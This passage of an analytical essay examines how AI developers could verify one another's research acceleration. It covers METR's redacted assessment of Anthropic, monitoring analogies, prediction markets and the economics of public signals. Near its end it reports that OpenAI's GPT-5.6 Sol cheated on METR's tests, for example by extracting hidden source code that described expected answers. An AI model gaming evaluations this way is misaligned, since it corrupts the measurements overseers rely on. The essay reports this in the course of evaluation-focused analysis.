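Training compute, the computing power used to build a model, is harder to hide because it requires large data centres. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a monitor that watched only compute would have missed it. Incidents such as the July hacking by OpenAI's agents are hard to deny, but they provide evidence only after harm has occurred, and that evidence is more about a company's safeguards than its speed. A less dramatic public measure is the rate of new discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, which METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined in August.

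### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure acceleration inside a developer. A small METR team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and even forecasts of how a future model would perform. The two employees who worked most closely with METR were, in its view, the two who knew most about measuring acceleration at Anthropic. They met the team often, collected data and commented on its analysis. There were limits. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information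 it considered too sensitive. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of all this at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025. The answer varied with the method:

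| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

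A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its old rate. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in the rate. The newer, unreleased models made that argument hard to sustain.

METR also gave reasons its estimate might be wrong. It could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast by comparison. The lower figure of 1.4 somewhat supports the second explanation. The estimate could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates how much more useful the models have become in practice.

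METR then estimated that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, with wide uncertainty, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On one reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, AI supplies 80 percent of the extra speed, and progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then make Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it (2 divided by 1.2), or somewhat more if AI was already helping before October 2025. A company can therefore be moving twice as fast as before although AI has not quite doubled its speed. If an agreement set its trigger at "a factor of two" without saying whether to compare current progress with past progress or with progress without AI, the parties could dispute whether the trigger had been reached.

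### Anthropic's August claim

That kind of dispute had already begun. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Two is an important number for Anthropic because of the doubling threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. By the time it crosses that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

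Anthropic also wrote a private version of the Risk Report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version's central estimate of the acceleration factor as just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

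The policy's test is whether a doubling is plausible, and readers of the public version had no way to learn that Anthropic thought it was, although "not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of an estimate just below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

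Anthropic's tests were also becoming less useful. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because models scored so well on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

The check also came late. As Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out, the August report covered events only up to 15 July. METR published its review nearly four months later, on 5 November. At 1.9 times the old rate, that gap amounts to about seven months of progress at the old rate.

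Outside review did catch mistakes. When METR reviewed the corresponding section of the February report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative response. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It judged the evidence in the report inadequate. So even if a company's self-assessment is right about the risk, it may not give rivals a good reason to believe it.

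### A verdict without the evidence

The November assessment had its own weakness, because Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's strongest evidence, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had taken place.

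In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish gave both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the redactions. The safety reason was that publishing the redacted material could help rivals go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The safety reason could be true even though the commercial one is convenient for Anthropic.

The published verdict still made several things close to common knowledge. Every developer can now assume the others know that METR looked inside Anthropic and concluded that progress had roughly doubled, and that Anthropic's co-founder said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Zvi, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were not confirming what they already believed.

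But the evidence did not become common knowledge, and METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even METR's researchers disagreed among themselves, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A rival also has reason for doubt because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. Its chief executive was also campaigning for a slowdown, which gave the company another reason to welcome an alarming result. The August report weakens this suspicion, because in it Anthropic erred on the side of understating the acceleration.

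Such doubts can stop a slowdown even if developer A trusts METR completely. If θ is 0.3, A must be at least 70 percent confident that developer B will slow down too. It can't be that confident if it thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that B believes the report.

Critics responded by calling for at least the US Congress to see the full report, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. That could help the US government decide what to do, while revealing less to competitors than publishing the full report would. It would do little for China's government, which would still have only METR's conclusions and might wonder what Congress had learned.

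McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. By late November, TechCrunch was reporting that Anthropic had warned it was very close to recursive self-improvement, according to a headline listed in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). The warning is some evidence of what Anthropic believes, but rivals still need a way to check it.

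METR appears to have published no comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google. The closest is its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. It examined a different danger, that AI agents inside a company might start operating outside its control. Apart from exceptions that METR noted, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. So rival developers will accept the same outside examiner, at least when the answers are less useful to competitors.

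### How the nuclear test ban shares its data

Governments have solved part of this problem for nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set up a worldwide network of stations that monitor the ground, oceans and air for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which sends the data and its own analysis to all member states. Under the treaty, those states make the final judgement about whether an event was a nuclear test.

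A government that distrusts the nuclear-test monitoring staff in Vienna can have its own seismologists examine the same recordings, and it knows that other governments can too. The network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 although the explosion was small, and nobody had to take the word of the United States or of any single laboratory. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is almost the reverse, because METR publishes the judgement and Anthropic withholds most of the data.

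Two differences limit the comparison. Waves from an underground explosion cross borders whether or not the country responsible cooperates, but outsiders can detect few signs of an AI company's internal research. Data on what speeds up AI research might also well help a rival to speed up, whereas a recording of an explosion doesn't teach anyone to build a better bomb. The treaty has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Countries still built and used a shared monitoring system without first settling whether the ban would bind them, which is mildly encouraging for AI.

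### Ways to check without helping rivals

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, would address the problem of unreleased models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This arrangement is separate from the acceleration assessment and has better terms. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If Anthropic interprets those categories narrowly, a future assessment could include much of what it removed in November.

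The drawback is that more people learn the company's secrets, and some of them may later work for a competitor. Evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise a company that can end their access. KSL reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. This is a weaker tie than a fee, though a sceptical rival could still object to it.

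Monitoring compute would intrude less on the research. Inspectors could count advanced chips and measure how much electricity data centres use. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed chips that occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of the training run. His proposal would require changing the chips and tracking where they go, and the saved copies would be worth stealing.

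Counting chips can help verify a slowdown that limits training, but METR's findings suggest that it is a poor way to detect acceleration. A more useful figure would be how much computing power a company uses to run AI agents that work on its own research. METR saw Anthropic's spending on AI agents, but an inspector reading an electricity meter could not tell whether the power was being used to run those agents or to serve customers.

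Developers could limit what rivals learn from their data by sealing it and agreeing in advance what to disclose. Each developer would record the same measurements in a file every month and deposit a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. An evaluator would then publish only the agreed results, such as whether growth was below 1.5 times the old rate, between 1.5 and 2, or above 2. In a dispute, an inspector could open the file and check it against the fingerprint. A fixed list of disclosures would also prevent a developer from publishing only its most alarming or most reassuring results.

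The fingerprint proves that nobody changed the data after depositing them, but not that the data were complete or honest in the first place, so someone still has to look at the original records. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a modest precedent, because Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. Broad bands also hide information. A developer at 1.97 would report the same band as one at 1.55, and METR's 95 percent interval for Anthropic would overlap two of the three bands.

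Several evaluators working independently could make a verdict more accurate and harder to dismiss. If three evaluators make unrelated errors of equal size, their average has three times the precision of one estimate. But evaluators who all rely on data supplied by the same company will share some errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three estimates raises the precision by only 50%, and adding more evaluators can at most double it. Giving each evaluator separate access to the original records would help more than adding evaluators.

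The larger benefit may be trust. A Chinese developer has little reason to rely on a nonprofit in Berkeley, and an American one would have similar doubts about an institute in Beijing. If each side chose one evaluator and both reached the same conclusion from the same sealed records, neither side could easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. However, an evaluator chosen by a rival would see the records most useful for racing. Developers might accept this only for a narrow set of measurements, with the evaluators working on site and taking nothing away.

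A growth factor suits such an exchange because it compares each developer with its own past. Two companies could both report that their progress had doubled without revealing which was ahead. This matters because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that the race was close tempted teams to cut safety. Publishing all the figures on the same day would also help, since no developer could wait to see its rivals' results before deciding whether to disclose its own. The growth factor would still reveal some information, because a company that learns its rival is accelerating faster can expect to fall behind.

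## Using forecasts and prediction markets as public signals

Evaluators can examine one company's records, but evidence about AI-driven acceleration is also scattered among employees, investors, chip suppliers and independent researchers. A forecast can combine what these people know without any of them having to reveal it.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract on a serious AI accident within the next year costs 30 cents. A trader whose evidence suggests a 50 percent chance expects to make 20 cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Traders with reassuring evidence sell and push it down. The resulting price is a public signal that people can read roughly as a probability. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus produce a similar signal by collecting people's probabilities and publishing a combined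 figure.

### When publication brings beliefs together

If people see the combined figure, revise their forecasts and then see the new figure, their beliefs can converge. McKelvey and Page proved in *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics* (1983, final version published in 1986) that if people start with the same prior, and a suitable summary of their probabilities (such as the average) becomes common knowledge, they must all hold the same probability. If each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms, they reach this agreement after a finite number of rounds of announcing the summary and revising. The result applies to market prices and to Delphi panels, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own.

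Suppose three researchers each think there is a 50 percent chance that acceleration is dangerous. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and all three tests come back alarming. Each researcher's estimate rises to 70 percent, which is also the published average. But an average that high is possible only if all three tests were alarming, and three alarming results justify a probability of 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93 percent. All three researchers say 93 percent in the second round and in every round after that.

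If the three had instead read the same test result, 70 percent would already have been the right forecast. Someone who sees only the first average can't tell these cases apart without knowing whether the forecasters have separate evidence.

People can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose two people each see a different coin toss and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50 percent, and neither learns anything from the average, although together they know the answer for certain. AI forecasters also start with different priors, so they can read the same report and still disagree.

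### Informative prices allow more than one outcome

A precise public signal can make both racing and slowing stable outcomes. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) shows that accurate private evidence can make a market price precise enough to have this effect. In the paper's model, many small players trade an asset whose value depends on the underlying facts, and then decide whether to take part in a joint action. When players have more accurate evidence, they trade more heavily on it, so the price follows the facts more closely. Random changes in the asset's supply keep the price from revealing the facts exactly.

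The error in the price is proportional to the square of the error in private evidence, so halving the private error cuts the price's error to a quarter. In the earlier example, with private errors of 0.1, a second outcome became possible once public errors fell below 0.2. Suppose a market price starts with errors of 0.2. If private errors halve to 0.05, the price's errors also fall to 0.05, well below the new cutoff of about 0.14. Better private evidence therefore makes a second outcome easier to reach when the public signal is a market price, whereas it made one harder to reach when the signal was a monitor's report of fixed accuracy.

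However, the price doesn't determine which outcome happens. Angeletos and Werning also find that when the asset's payoff depends on the joint action, the same facts can lead to more than one market price. A market on whether developers will slow down could behave this way. A high price would encourage each developer to slow down and a low price would discourage them, so either price could turn out to be right.

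The result is weaker if the asset is only loosely related to the relevant facts. A contract on benchmark scores, for instance, might be a poor guide to danger however well informed its traders are. If the relationship stays loose as private evidence improves, there is again only one outcome in the limit.

### A price that prevents what it predicts

Suppose a serious AI accident has a probability of 0.6 if developers race and 0.1 if they slow down, and governments have agreed to start a slowdown whenever the market price of an accident exceeds 0.5. A price of 0.6 triggers the slowdown, so the probability falls to 0.1 and the price is too high. A price of 0.1 does not trigger it, so the probability stays at 0.6 and the price is too low. No other price is accurate either, because the probability is 0.1 whenever the price is above 0.5 and 0.6 otherwise.

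The sharp trigger is part of the problem. If governments made the chance of a slowdown equal to the price, a price of 0.4 would be correct, because 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4. But there would then be a 60 percent chance that developers kept racing even though racing is very dangerous.

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies the same problem for company boards and bank supervisors. Suppose a board wants to replace its chief executive if the company is worth less than 50 under him, and a replacement would add 20. A company worth 40 under him then trades at 60, because investors expect the board to replace him. A company worth 60 under him also trades at 60, because investors expect the board to keep him. The board therefore can't tell from a price of 60 whether the company is worth 40 or 60 under him.

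The board can tell the two companies apart if its own evidence is good enough. If its estimate is never wrong by more than 9, the estimate will be between 31 and 49 for the first company and between 51 and 69 for the second. If the error can be as large as 12, the two ranges overlap. In general, the ranges stay separate only if the largest possible error is less than half of what the intervention adds. When the largest error is just below that limit, a board that watches the share price may still intervene too often, because other equilibria exist. When it is well above the limit, no price is consistent with what the board would do, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trade.

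Even if traders know the facts perfectly, a market price can be ambiguous. A low price on a contract that pays out if an AI accident happens might mean that AI is safe or that traders expect governments to step in. A government would need evidence from inside the companies to tell which, so a market can add to what a monitor finds but can't replace the monitor.

One remedy Bond and colleagues suggest is a second market on the intervention itself. If a contract on an accident trades at 0.1 and a contract on a slowdown trades close to 1, traders think the danger is real and expect governments to deal with it. If both prices are low, traders think there is little danger. Another remedy is for the decision-maker to publish its own evidence.

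### Betting on a world without a slowdown

A conditional market avoids the circularity because traders bet on whether an accident will happen if there is no slowdown. If a slowdown happens, all bets are cancelled and refunded. In the example, the price should be 0.6 whatever traders expect governments to do.

But refunds remove traders' incentive to bet accurately if a price above 0.5 always triggers a slowdown, because nobody who bets at such a price wins or loses money. Governments could preserve the incentive by occasionally ignoring the trigger at random, but few would accept even a small chance of ignoring a credible warning of disaster. Conditional markets are also rare, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* attributes to the nuisance of refunds and to sports betting attracting more customers.

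The same essay's deeper objection is that conditional prices don't show causes. If the opposition tends to win elections when the economy is bad, a market may predict a weak economy after an opposition victory even if the opposition's policies would help.

For AI, the error could make a useful slowdown look harmful. Suppose the situation is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. In the dangerous case, the probability of an accident is 0.6 without a slowdown and 0.1 with one. In the safe case, it is 0.02 without a slowdown and 0 with one. Traders don't know which case they are in, but governments will find out more before they decide, and will slow development in 90 percent of dangerous cases and 10 percent of safe ones.

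| | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Conditional price if there is a slowdown | 9% |
| Conditional price if there is no slowdown | 7.8% |
| True risk if governments always slow development | 5% |
| True risk if they never do | 31% |

The conditional prices are accurate, but they make a slowdown appear to raise the risk slightly, because most slowdowns happen in the dangerous case. The distortion disappears if traders know as much as governments do when governments decide whether to slow down, which is another reason for a monitor to publish its findings.

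Traders can't bet directly on the causal question, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasting systems might come closer to answering it by combining conditional forecasts for many variables. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

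### Asking about inputs, and asking for reasons

Forecasters can avoid much of the circularity by predicting things that a slowdown won't have time to change. A monitor could ask them what it will find when it measures last quarter's acceleration, rather than whether there will be an accident next year. Last quarter's acceleration has already happened, so no later decision can change it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot study of forecasts about acceleration.

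Zvi reports that OpenAI has since suggested another possible measure, the perplexity of its base models (how badly they predict text), which falls as models improve. A market on OpenAI's next published figure would be easy to settle. But OpenAI would control the answer, and people could still disagree about how much danger a given figure implies.

Forecasters can also explain their numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated method exists for estimating the chance that AI will destroy humanity, and that governments owe the public reasons for costly policies. The essay accepts that forecasts are useful on other questions, so its objection applies more strongly to a market on catastrophe than to one on next quarter's test scores. Reasons would also help with the other problems in this section by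 showing whether a forecaster gives a low number because she expects a slowdown, and whether five forecasters all rely on the same report.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Public forecasts disagree widely, partly because they concern different events. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. It also cites an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030.

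The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything comes later still.

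After METR's November report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts for the project. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* was more cautious.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Metaculus and Manifold, as cited in December 2025 | 50% by 2030 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
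| Superhuman AI Researcher | Zvi, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually everything | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts are conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a slowdown succeeds, a reader who overlooks that condition could wrongly conclude that the forecasts failed.

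METR's report changed the project's forecasts quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance that in November AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more, the factor they derive from METR's estimates. Five days after METR published, all of the project's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they called the report the biggest single reason. It's less clear how far broader aggregates such as Metaculus or the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel moved.

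Zvi thinks such large revisions show an earlier mistake, because people inside the companies had already been warning about rapid progress. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. But a company's claim about itself is weaker evidence than an outside evaluator's, so it was reasonable to give METR's estimate more weight. The drawback is that many forecasts now depend on one report whose strongest evidence is secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much".

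The investor and author Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from different data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the fast forecasts imply. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. His analysis uses little data from Anthropic, whereas METR studied only Anthropic and measured progress on well-specified tasks. Both could be right. They differ on how far test scores carry over to messy research, and averaging their forecasts would hide that disagreement.

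### How good the forecasts have been

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

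In one example from Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of math problems, that year. Some experts it cites regard the forecasters' misses as one large error, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. If they are right, the long list of misses is weaker evidence of bad forecasting methods than it looks, and averaging many forecasts won't help much because the errors don't cancel out.

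The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75 percent, and by November they estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

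### Thin trading, insiders and manipulation

A market price reflects what informed people know only if they find it worthwhile to trade. Bond and Goldstein (2009) show in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* that a government that acts on a price can weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know, which makes the price less informative. People also have less reason to bet on a catastrophe, because a winning bet may pay out when money is worth little or nobody is left to collect it.

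Existing markets also leave room for profit. One developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large prediction market, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how typical traders do. The forecasting company FutureSearch made a more ordinary 6 percent on $100,000 between June and September. Both results suggest that some prices were wrong and that a well-informed trader could identify them.

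The best-informed traders on AI-driven acceleration would be insiders. METR's team and its contacts at Anthropic knew the result of the acceleration assessment before anyone else. If a market had put the chance of that result at 4 percent, one of them could have turned $1,000 into $25,000. Such trades would make the price more accurate, but they would also leak confidential information, and outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading. A developer's employees could also influence the outcome, for example by delaying a model until after a contract expires.

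Manipulation is a danger once a price triggers a decision. Suppose that a slowdown begins if the price in the conditional market rises above 0.5, that the price should be 0.6, and that a developer wants to keep it at 0.49 to prevent the slowdown. The developer would have to sell contracts for 11 cents less than they are worth, so selling a million of them would cost it about $110,000 on average. That is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a larger market would attract more buyers and raise the cost. Manipulation is even easier for someone who wants a slowdown, because if she pushes the price above 0.5, the slowdown begins and the market refunds her bets.

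AI systems now make a growing share of the trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, another large prediction market. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen predicts that AI systems will soon dominate such sites, though he has an incentive to say so because he sells such a system. Many of these systems run on models from a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A price set by thousands of accounts could therefore depend on a handful of models, built by the same developers whose pace the market is supposed to help govern.

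## Keeping headline indicators from causing overreaction

A market price or a monitor's report can help developers act together because they all see the same number. But if the number is wrong, they all make the same mistake. Developers that rely on their own tests also make mistakes, but those mistakes differ and partly cancel out across the industry.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, ask whether people who want to act alike rely too much on public evidence. In their model, each party chooses how far to go instead of simply whether to act. For AI, the choice could be how cautiously to proceed, where the right degree of caution equals the danger level θ. As before, private readings of θ have precision τx and the public reading has precision τy. A party wants to be close to θ and also close to the others, and w is the weight it puts on matching them. Its best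 choice is

(1 − w) × its estimate of θ + w × its estimate of the average choice.

Suppose the two readings are equally precise and w is 0.75. If accuracy were all that mattered, each party would give both readings a weight of 0.5. But if everyone did that, the public reading would be a better guide to the average choice than any party's private reading, so a party that wants to match the others should raise the weight on the public reading to 0.69. Once everyone does so, the best weight is 0.76, then 0.78, and so on. The steps end at

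τy / (τy + (1 − w)τx),

which is 0.8 in this example. If the public reading is 0.2 too high and the private errors cancel out, the average choice is 0.16 too high. It would have been only 0.10 too high if the parties had cared only about accuracy. Each party is behaving rationally, given what the others do.

### When a better headline does harm

Morris and Shin judge the result by how close the parties' choices are to θ. They give matching no value for the group, because they assume that whatever one party gains by guessing the others' choices well, another loses. The average squared error is then

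(τy + (1 − w)²τx) / (τy + (1 − w)τx)².

A slightly more precise public reading makes this error larger if w is above one half and

τx/τy > 1/((2w − 1)(1 − w)).

The improvement leads the parties to rely more on a poor number, and the extra reliance does more damage than the improvement does good. With w at 0.75 and private precision set to 1, the formulas give these results:

| Precision of the public reading | Average squared error | Error if parties cared only about accuracy |
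|---|---|---|
| No public reading | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Svensson (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, shows that the model mostly supports openness by central banks, although many readers took the paper as an argument against it. The expression (2w − 1)(1 − w) has a maximum of one eighth, at w = 0.75, so making the public reading more precise can do harm only if private evidence is over eight times as precise. If private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the standard deviation of public errors would have to exceed 0.28. At w = 0.625 or 0.875, private evidence would have to be over 10.7 times as precise.

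Svensson thinks such a ratio is very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on economic data than any private firm. His argument is less reassuring for AI, where developers have the best evidence. But each developer has this evidence only about itself, so a monitor with access to several companies could easily know more about the industry as a whole.

A headline can also be worse than no headline even when making it more precise would help. When w is 0.75, the parties do better with the public reading only if it is at least half as precise as the private ones. In general, it must be at least 2w − 1 times as precise, so a public reading as precise as the private ones always helps.

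Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that this share approaches 1 when matching matters a great deal. They also showed that publishing a more precise estimate can be worse if people share a mistaken belief. In their example, w is 0.5 and two parties' private readings contain a common error. An official can publish either a best estimate that contains some of the same error or an independent estimate with twice the variance. In one case they plot, the average squared error is 0.39 with the best estimate and 0.35 with the independent one. Svensson replied that an official who simply pooled the private readings would pick up less of the common error, so publishing the best estimate would be better, with an average squared error of 0.20.

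AI developers could easily share a mistake of this kind, since they read the same benchmarks and hire from one another. A monitor that also relies on those benchmarks may add less than one that uses a rougher but independent method.

### Matching has value in a slowdown

Whether people rely too much on public information depends on how much the group gains when they align their choices. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows that the best use of information depends on this gain. Morris and Shin set it to zero. This may suit traders who try to outguess one another, but not a joint slowdown, which achieves little unless enough developers take part.

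If each party's loss from a mismatch is also a loss to the group, the parties instead rely too little on the public reading, because each ignores the benefit to the others of being easier to match. With equal precisions and w at 0.75, they give it a weight of 0.8 in equilibrium, but the weight that is best for everyone is 0.875. In this version, a more precise public reading always helps.

So the theory favours publishing the best available measure of AI-driven acceleration. Errors can still do harm, because developers who all follow a figure that is too low will race together into danger. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) also finds that the original warning applies with considerably more force when a central bank acts on the economy directly as well. A government that could limit training by law would be in a similar position.

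### How much people rely on public evidence

*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) tested the model on 288 people in Strasbourg, mostly students. A computer drew a number between 50 and 450 for each pair of participants. Both saw the same reading of the number, and each also saw a private reading. Every reading could be wrong by up to 10. Participants earned more by choosing a figure close to the true number and close to their partner's choice. The experimenters changed how much each kind of closeness counted between stages.

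The table gives the average weight on the common reading. Where there are two figures, they are for the first and second halves of the rounds. The stages came in a different order in the control sessions.

| Weight on matching, w | Equilibrium | Standard sessions | Control sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.52 | Not tested |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.52, 0.54 |
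| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.82 |

People did rely more on the common reading when matching counted for more, but less than the theory predicts. When w was 0.5, practice didn't bring them closer to the prediction. Even when only matching counted, they kept using their private readings, which stopped them from matching fully. (Any shared rule is an equilibrium in that case. The table gives the value that the theory approaches as w rises to 1.)

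Cornand and Heinemann attribute most of the gap to people thinking only a step or two ahead. Participants also underestimated how much the common reading revealed about their partner's beliefs. If people reason this way, more precise public information always improves accuracy, even when matching has no value for the group.

Mismatches in this experiment cost both partners money. When w was 0.5, a pair would have earned the most by giving the common reading a weight of 0.75, but participants gave it only 0.52 to 0.59. If developers behave the same way, they will respond too little to a good public measure of acceleration.

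The participants knew exactly how accurate each reading was, but people who read a headline about AI usually don't. A reader who mistakes a rough estimate for an exact measurement will overreact to it even with no wish to match others. With AI indicators, this mistake is probably a greater danger than the wish to match others.

### One model, two very different scores

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's graph of time horizons had become the leading evidence for exponential progress in AI, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

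Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
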